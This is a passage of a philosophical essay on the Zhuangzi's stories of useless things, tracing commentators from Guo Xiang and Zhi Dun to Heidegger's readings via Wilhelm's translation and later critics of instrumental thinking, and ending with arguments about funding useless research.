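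Guo Xiang finds a political role for the useless. Where chapter 4 describes the Holy Man as *bucai*, he explains that a king has none of the particular talents of his officials. The sharp-eyed therefore see for him, the clever plan for him and the brave defend him. The talented all depend on a king who has no such talent and so leaves them to their work. This resembles the argument about the ground underfoot, where the part in use depends on the part that isn't. But a king who keeps a government running is useful to everyone in it, unlike the tree Ziqi saw, which nobody could use for anything.

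According to the *Biographies of Eminent Monks*, a sixth-century collection, the Buddhist monk Zhi Dun (314–366) was discussing chapter 1 with friends who defined freedom, much as Guo Xiang had, as following one's own nature. He objected that the tyrant Jie and the bandit Zhi were cruel by nature, so by this definition they too were free. Jie is the king who executed Guan Longfeng, one of the two good ministers in Confucius's warning to Yan Hui. In a surviving passage of his own commentary, Zhi Dun adds that a hungry man who has eaten his fill once is only briefly content and hasn't forgotten feasts. For him, freedom belongs to the mind of the perfected person, who no longer has such cravings.

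Guo Xiang might answer that Jie went beyond his proper limits. He would then need to explain how anyone can recognise those limits without already judging Jie by some other standard, and he could not draw that explanation from the gourd or the tree. Zhi Dun's version keeps more of chapter 1's criticism of ambition, but few people could live up to his ideal.

### Do the stories teach survival?

The disciples assume that the tree stories are about staying alive, and many modern readers agree. As Buckingham puts the argument in *Free and Easy Rambling With Zhuangzi*, useful trees and useful people are liable to be chopped down. His example is a minister who busily makes himself useful until keeping him no longer seems expedient, and who then loses his post or his life. This minister is more like the goose than the tree, because he is in danger once he is no longer useful.

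Much in the book supports the survival reading. Confucius hears about the bird called Listless while he is under siege and has gone seven days without cooked food. When his visitor asks whether he hates the thought of dying, he says he certainly does, and the visitor offers him, in Watson's translation, "a way to keep from dying". Later in chapter 20, Zhuangzi aims his crossbow at a strange magpie. The magpie is after a mantis, the mantis is after a cicada, and all three have forgotten their own safety. Zhuangzi shudders, throws down the bow and runs, with the park keeper shouting after him. He is unhappy for three months because he forgot his own body. Kwong adds that Zhuangzi's comparison of the weasel with the tree in chapter 1 would lose its point if an early death were no misfortune.

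Watson's introduction describes a very different ideal. The free man finds death no less desirable than life, and he stays in society without struggling for wealth, fame or safety. In chapter 23, Nanrong Zhu asks Laozi for the basic rule of preserving life. Laozi tells him to be like a baby, but when Nanrong Zhu asks whether this is the highest stage, Laozi answers "Not yet!" Chapter 20 tells the siege story a second time. In this version Confucius beats time on a withered branch and sings, and says that since nobody knows where things begin or end, all they can do is wait. In chapter 18, as Kwong notes, Zhuangzi celebrates after his wife dies.

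The idea of a natural span removes much of this conflict. To complete it is to live out the years that Heaven gives, which are limited, rather than to live as long as possible. Someone can therefore object to cutting down a tree halfway through its life and still accept its death from old age. Zhuangzi's wife had grown old and raised children, so his singing after her death doesn't contradict what he says about the trees.

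It does not remove all of it, however, and chapter 4 contains the hardest case. The envoy with the ice water fears a punishment that could cut his span short. Confucius gives him practical advice about carrying messages, but also tells him to do what the situation requires and forget himself, since he will then have no time to love life and hate death. For the envoy, at least, completing his natural span is not the first concern.

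## Heidegger and later critics of instrumental thinking

In twentieth-century Germany, philosophers began to use the *Zhuangzi* to criticise modern technology. Martin Buber, who published a German selection of its stories in 1910, told an audience in 1928 that Europeans could not go back to a time before machines. According to *Technology and the Way* (Nelson, 2014), Buber thought they could still learn from Daoism to doubt the value of success, because people who gain the power to reach a goal tend to lose sight of what they wanted.

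Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) knew Buber's book. After giving a lecture in Bremen in October 1930, he surprised a dinner party by asking his host for a copy and reading aloud the argument between Zhuangzi and Huizi about whether anyone can know that fish are happy. *Heidegger's Daoist Turn* (Nelson, 2019) tells this story and follows Heidegger's later interest in the two friends' debates about uselessness. He quoted their debate about the ground underfoot in 1945, as Germany was losing the war, and their debate about the shu tree in 1962.

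### The letters of March 1945

On 2 March 1945 Heidegger wrote to his wife that "the unnecessary" was what he meant by "Being". He had copied out a short conversation between two Chinese thinkers for her, but the editor of the published letters left it out. Three days later he sent the same conversation to his brother Fritz. In *Heidegger's Interpretation of Zhuangzi's Notion "the Necessity of the Unnecessary"*, Han (2026) uses the letter to Fritz to identify the conversation as the exchange about the ground underfoot.

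By "beings" Heidegger meant everything that exists, such as trees, hammers and people. In "Poverty", a lecture of June 1945, he described Being, which is not itself one of these things, as what lets each being be what it is and how it is. He told Fritz that he found the distinction between Being and beings more and more enigmatic. In Zhuangzi's example, the patch under the man's feet corresponds to the beings that people use, and the earth around it corresponds to Being, which nobody uses but on which everything useful depends.

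### What Wilhelm's translation added

Heidegger took the conversation from Richard Wilhelm's 1912 German translation. Wilhelm titled it "The Necessity of the Unnecessary" and mostly translated *yong* there with words for need rather than use. But at the end of chapter 4, he used *nützlich* ("useful") and *nutzlos* ("useless"). The Chinese phrases in the two passages differ by one word, and most translators treat them as equivalent. Nelson finds "necessity" an unfortunate choice and wonders why Wilhelm made the distinction.

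The choice goes with a change in Huizi's first line, which says in Chinese that Zhuangzi's words are useless, but in German that he talks about unnecessary things. The German turns an insult into a description of Zhuangzi's subject and makes "the unnecessary" sound like something a philosopher could investigate. Heidegger would have found it harder to connect the original insult with Being.

"Necessity" does suit Zhuangzi's reasoning, since the foothold is of no use without the earth around it. But Wilhelm goes back to "of use" when Zhuangzi asks about the foothold, so in his translation Zhuangzi shows that the foothold would lose its use and concludes that the unnecessary is necessary. The Chinese text uses *yong* throughout.

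The German word *nötig* ("necessary") comes from *Not*, which means need or distress. Heidegger relied on this derivation in "Poverty". He said that ordinary poor people lack what they need, while the truly poor lack only what they do not need. In his account, needed things come from compulsion, and the unneeded comes from what is "free and open". He then split *Notwendigkeit* ("necessity") into *Not* and *wenden* ("to turn"), so that it meant turning need aside, and concluded that freedom is necessity. This explains how he could call the unnecessary necessary without contradicting himself. But it gives no reason to believe him, because the parts of a German word cannot show what human beings require, and nothing in the Chinese word suggests the same idea.

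### The "Evening Conversation"

Heidegger wrote the "Evening Conversation" in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered. In it, two German prisoners, one younger and one older, talk in a Russian camp. The younger man has felt something healing in the vast forest around them. They contrast this healing with what they call devastation, *Verwüstung*, a word that contains the German for "desert". Devastation has a single law, which in Han's translation is that "the necessary is the most necessary and the only necessary thing". People who live by this law treat things as resources for their needs and items in their calculations.

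The two men oppose devastation with a kind of thinking that they describe as pure waiting. Unlike ordinary waiting, it has no definite object, such as release from a camp, and it lets things rest in themselves. The men conclude that the Germans, now a useless people, must learn to wait in this way. The older man ends by reciting the conversation about the ground underfoot without naming either speaker.

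Heidegger had at first been enthusiastic about National Socialism. Nelson reads the dialogue as an attempt to confront the regime's malice rather than excuse it, and notes that the two men reject nationalism. But the older man says that the war is only a consequence of a devastation that has been eating away at the earth for centuries. In other writings of the period, Heidegger saw the same process in communism and "Americanism". This makes the dialogue a poor reckoning with the war, because blaming a centuries-old process that includes both sides leaves little room for anyone's guilt. Chapter 4 of the *Zhuangzi* is more direct, since Confucius's warning about Wei concerns a particular ruler.

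Han also points out that Heidegger never explains in the dialogue why unnecessary thinking is necessary. Han guesses that without it people would reduce everything to its utility. Heidegger would then still have to explain why people should leave things as they are. Han suspects that he turned to Zhuangzi's example because he had no strong enough argument of his own. The example cannot provide one, because it gives a reason to keep the surrounding earth only for the sake of the foothold.

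### Can the useless be Being?

Han accepts that the comparison is partly apt, since the foothold depends on the earth around it much as beings depend on Being. But in the *Zhuangzi* the useless and the useful are both beings. The surrounding earth is only more ground, and the gourd and the shu tree are only very large plants. The useless and the useful can also become each other. The man makes unused ground useful by walking onto it, and his foothold becomes useless if the rest of the earth disappears. For Heidegger, however, Being can never become a being.

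Heidegger might answer that he was only drawing an analogy, though he words the point more strongly in the letter to his wife. A better defence is that Han compares the foothold with the patches next to it, not with the earth as a whole. The man can step onto any patch but never stands on the whole expanse, which he needs because nobody can say in advance where he will go. In this respect the earth is more like Being than Han allows. But it is still ground, and it matters to the man because he may walk on it. If Heidegger drops that feature to make the earth resemble Being, the example no longer shows why anyone should care about the rest of the earth.

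### The lecture of 1962

In a lecture on traditional and technological language on 18 July 1962, Heidegger quoted the whole conversation about the shu tree. As Nelson explains it, Heidegger's argument starts from the claim that modern technology makes usefulness the measure of everything. People come to see things as stock to order and use up, and one another as human resources. Language becomes a means of passing on information, and education becomes training for practical results.

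Heidegger thought that this left out what ordinary inherited language does. When people talk about the things around them, they show those things and let them appear. In his view, anyone who dismisses such talk as a crude, prescientific version of technical language loses touch with the things themselves. Heidegger identified the useless with the "sense of things", which nobody makes and nobody can make anything from. He said that useful things get their meaning from the useless, and he wanted his listeners to awaken "a sense for the useless".

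The shu tree passage suits a lecture on language because Huizi brings up the tree to call Zhuangzi's words big and useless. Heidegger's own philosophy attracted similar complaints, and Nelson suggests that he may have recognised the accusation.

Wilhelm's translation again helped Heidegger. In the Chinese, Zhuangzi ends by saying that nothing can trouble the tree because it is useless. Wilhelm turns this into advice by having Zhuangzi ask why anyone should worry that a thing has no use. He keeps the preceding line, that no axe will cut the tree's life short, but his ending emphasizes Zhuangzi's other claim, that Huizi can stop asking what the tree is for, which was the only claim Heidegger needed.

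Heidegger did not keep to this view, though. In the same lecture he called the sense for the useless the most needful thing of all, because the useful depends on it. This repeats Zhuangzi's argument about the ground underfoot, and anyone who follows it still looks after the useless for the sake of the useful.

It is also doubtful that looking at things as useful must hide what they are. Carpenter Shi knows about the oak's wood from judging timber. Heidegger could reply that Shi knows only how wood behaves when people make demands on it. That is fair, but what Shi knows about the oak is still true, even if it is incomplete.

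### How deep the influence goes

Scholars disagree about how much Heidegger took from Daoism. The Chinese philosopher Xia Kejun argues that his thinking took a Daoist turn in the mid-1940s. Nelson argues more modestly, in a 2019 article, that Daoist texts left traces that changed it. Heidegger certainly worked on these texts in those years, and he spent the spring and summer of 1946 translating parts of the *Daodejing*, the other classic of early Daoism, with the visiting scholar Xiao Shiyi. But the central word of his later philosophy, *Gelassenheit* ("releasement", or letting things be), already had a long history in German. He could have found it in the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart, in the philosopher Schelling, or in Buber and Wilhelm, who both used it to explain Daoism, so his use of the word doesn't show how much he took from Daoism.

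Nelson (2024), in *Heidegger and Dao*, reports that scholars used to treat Heidegger's connection to Daoism as a personal quirk, and that more of them now regard the Daoist books as a crucial source that he concealed. Nelson calls it a "quasi- or semi-Daoist turn". Heidegger would probably have resisted even this description, since he later said that a change in the technological world had to come from the European tradition, not from adopting Zen Buddhism or other Eastern experiences.

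In the letter to his wife, Heidegger wrote that the unnecessary was what he meant by Being, which suggests that he recognised in Zhuangzi an idea he already had. But he had known the *Zhuangzi* since at least 1930, so the letter does not establish where the idea first came from.

### Obsolete and broken things

Kwek (2018), in *The Importance of Being Useless*, compares the shrine oak with other useless things, such as mass-produced goods. She reads the oak as material that resists human production, because nobody can turn it into boats, coffins or beams, and this uselessness lets it flourish. Her account of mass-produced goods comes from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who argued that industry produces today what will be rejects tomorrow. The old product still works, but once people have used its replacement, they decide that it was never much good and throw it away.

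Other things become useless and then gain a new power. Kwek retells an essay by Alfred Sohn-Rethel in which a Neapolitan repairs his boat's motor with a stick he found in the street, then uses the same motor to make coffee. She also describes how the Yoruba of south-western Nigeria protect property from thieves with objects called *ààlè*. They make these from things like corncobs, old shoes and broken plates, and the only rule is that the materials must be useless. The owner uses them to warn thieves that they may end up in the same condition. In both cases people find another use for something that has failed at its first one, as Zhuangzi told Huizi to do with his gourd, whereas nobody finds another use for the oak's timber.

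Ding, in *A Daoist Heidegger*, describes a related proposal by the philosopher Graham Parkes, who compares Carpenter Shi's useless wood with the broken tools in *Being and Time*, Heidegger's main early work. Heidegger wrote that people use tools without thinking, but when a tool breaks down, they can see it and the things around it in a new way. The comparison is loose, because a tool has to work before it can break down, and the oak was never a tool. The oak's uselessness also doesn't make Shi look at it more closely, since he walks straight past it.

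Kwek concludes that the oak is "neither end nor a means", in reply to Immanuel Kant, who held that people must treat human beings as ends and never merely as means. Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with the oak's speech in the carpenter's dream, where it says that its uselessness is of great use to itself and so treats its own life as an end. The carpenter's behavior after the dream supports her better. He hushes his apprentice, and Kwek takes this to mean that for him the oak is now listening. Whether or not the oak counts as an end, he has gone from assessing its timber to worrying about its opinion of him.

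### Huizi and "identity thinking"

Kwong describes Huizi's outlook with a term from Theodor Adorno, another twentieth-century German philosopher. "Identity thinking" is the habit of putting a particular thing under a general concept and taking that concept for the whole truth about it. Adorno thought this did violence to what was particular about the thing. He did not want to give up concepts, so he proposed arranging several around an object without treating any as the final description. In Kwong's view, Huizi is guilty of identity thinking when he judges the shu tree by whether anyone can make something out of it.

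The term "identity thinking" fits the gourd better, since Huizi could see the gourd only as a container. But identity thinking is different from thinking in means and ends. A botanist might believe that a tree's species is the whole truth about it without wanting to use the tree. The traveller who bought the salve thought entirely about means and ends, which is why he saw more in it than the silk bleachers did. Curing Huizi of identity thinking might only make him better at finding uses for things, which would endanger the tree.

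### Useless research and rest

People also cite these stories to defend research and leisure. One example is *The Usefulness of the Useless*, an essay in Caltech's student newspaper, The California Tech. It discusses a digital artwork that sold for $69 million and office jobs that the people doing them consider pointless, then ends with a defence of basic research. It cites the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who boasted in 1940 that number theory had never done anybody any good. Within a few decades, number theory had become central to cryptography. The essay also cites Abraham Flexner, who argued in 1939 that most of the great scientific discoveries came from curiosity rather than a wish to be useful. It concludes that people should not be too quick to cut down the useless tree, because it might one day offer the shelter or inspiration they need.

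The essay applies the argument about the gourd to the tree. That argument defends a useless thing by pointing to a use that nobody has noticed yet, but with the shu tree, Zhuangzi asked Huizi to stop looking for uses. Hardy was closer to this position than the essay is, since he was proud that number theory was useless and valued it for its beauty. Its later use in cryptography did not make beauty a better reason to value it.

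The essay treats rest the same way. It regrets that people have trouble valuing leisure for its own sake, but in the same sentence calls leisure useful for well-being, innovation and happiness. An employer who allows naps because they make staff more inventive has a reason to stop allowing them if they don't. The man in Zhuangzi's story can sleep under the shu tree whether or not it gives him ideas.

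Defending useless things by their later uses therefore still judges them by usefulness, only over a longer period. This defence works for Hardy's number theory, which was eventually put to use, but it gives no reason to keep a subject that never becomes useful. A defender can answer that no one knows in advance which subjects will become useful. That is the argument about the ground underfoot, and it is a good reason to fund a wide range of work without demanding a use from each project. But it still values the whole range for its results.

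Universities and governments can reasonably object to anyone who refuses altogether to judge work by its usefulness. They spend other people's money, and they have to explain why number theory should get some of it when hospitals need it too. Unlike the tree, which can do without human help, a mathematician needs a salary. If the mathematician says only that usefulness is the wrong question, funders have no way to choose between number theory and any other useless subject.

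People can justify spending without appealing to usefulness. A city can pay for a park because people like being there, and a government can pay for mathematics because it thinks understanding numbers is worthwhile in itself. Hardy could have accepted that reason. But someone must still decide how much number theory is worth compared with a hospital or a park, and the man under the tree has stopped making such comparisons.
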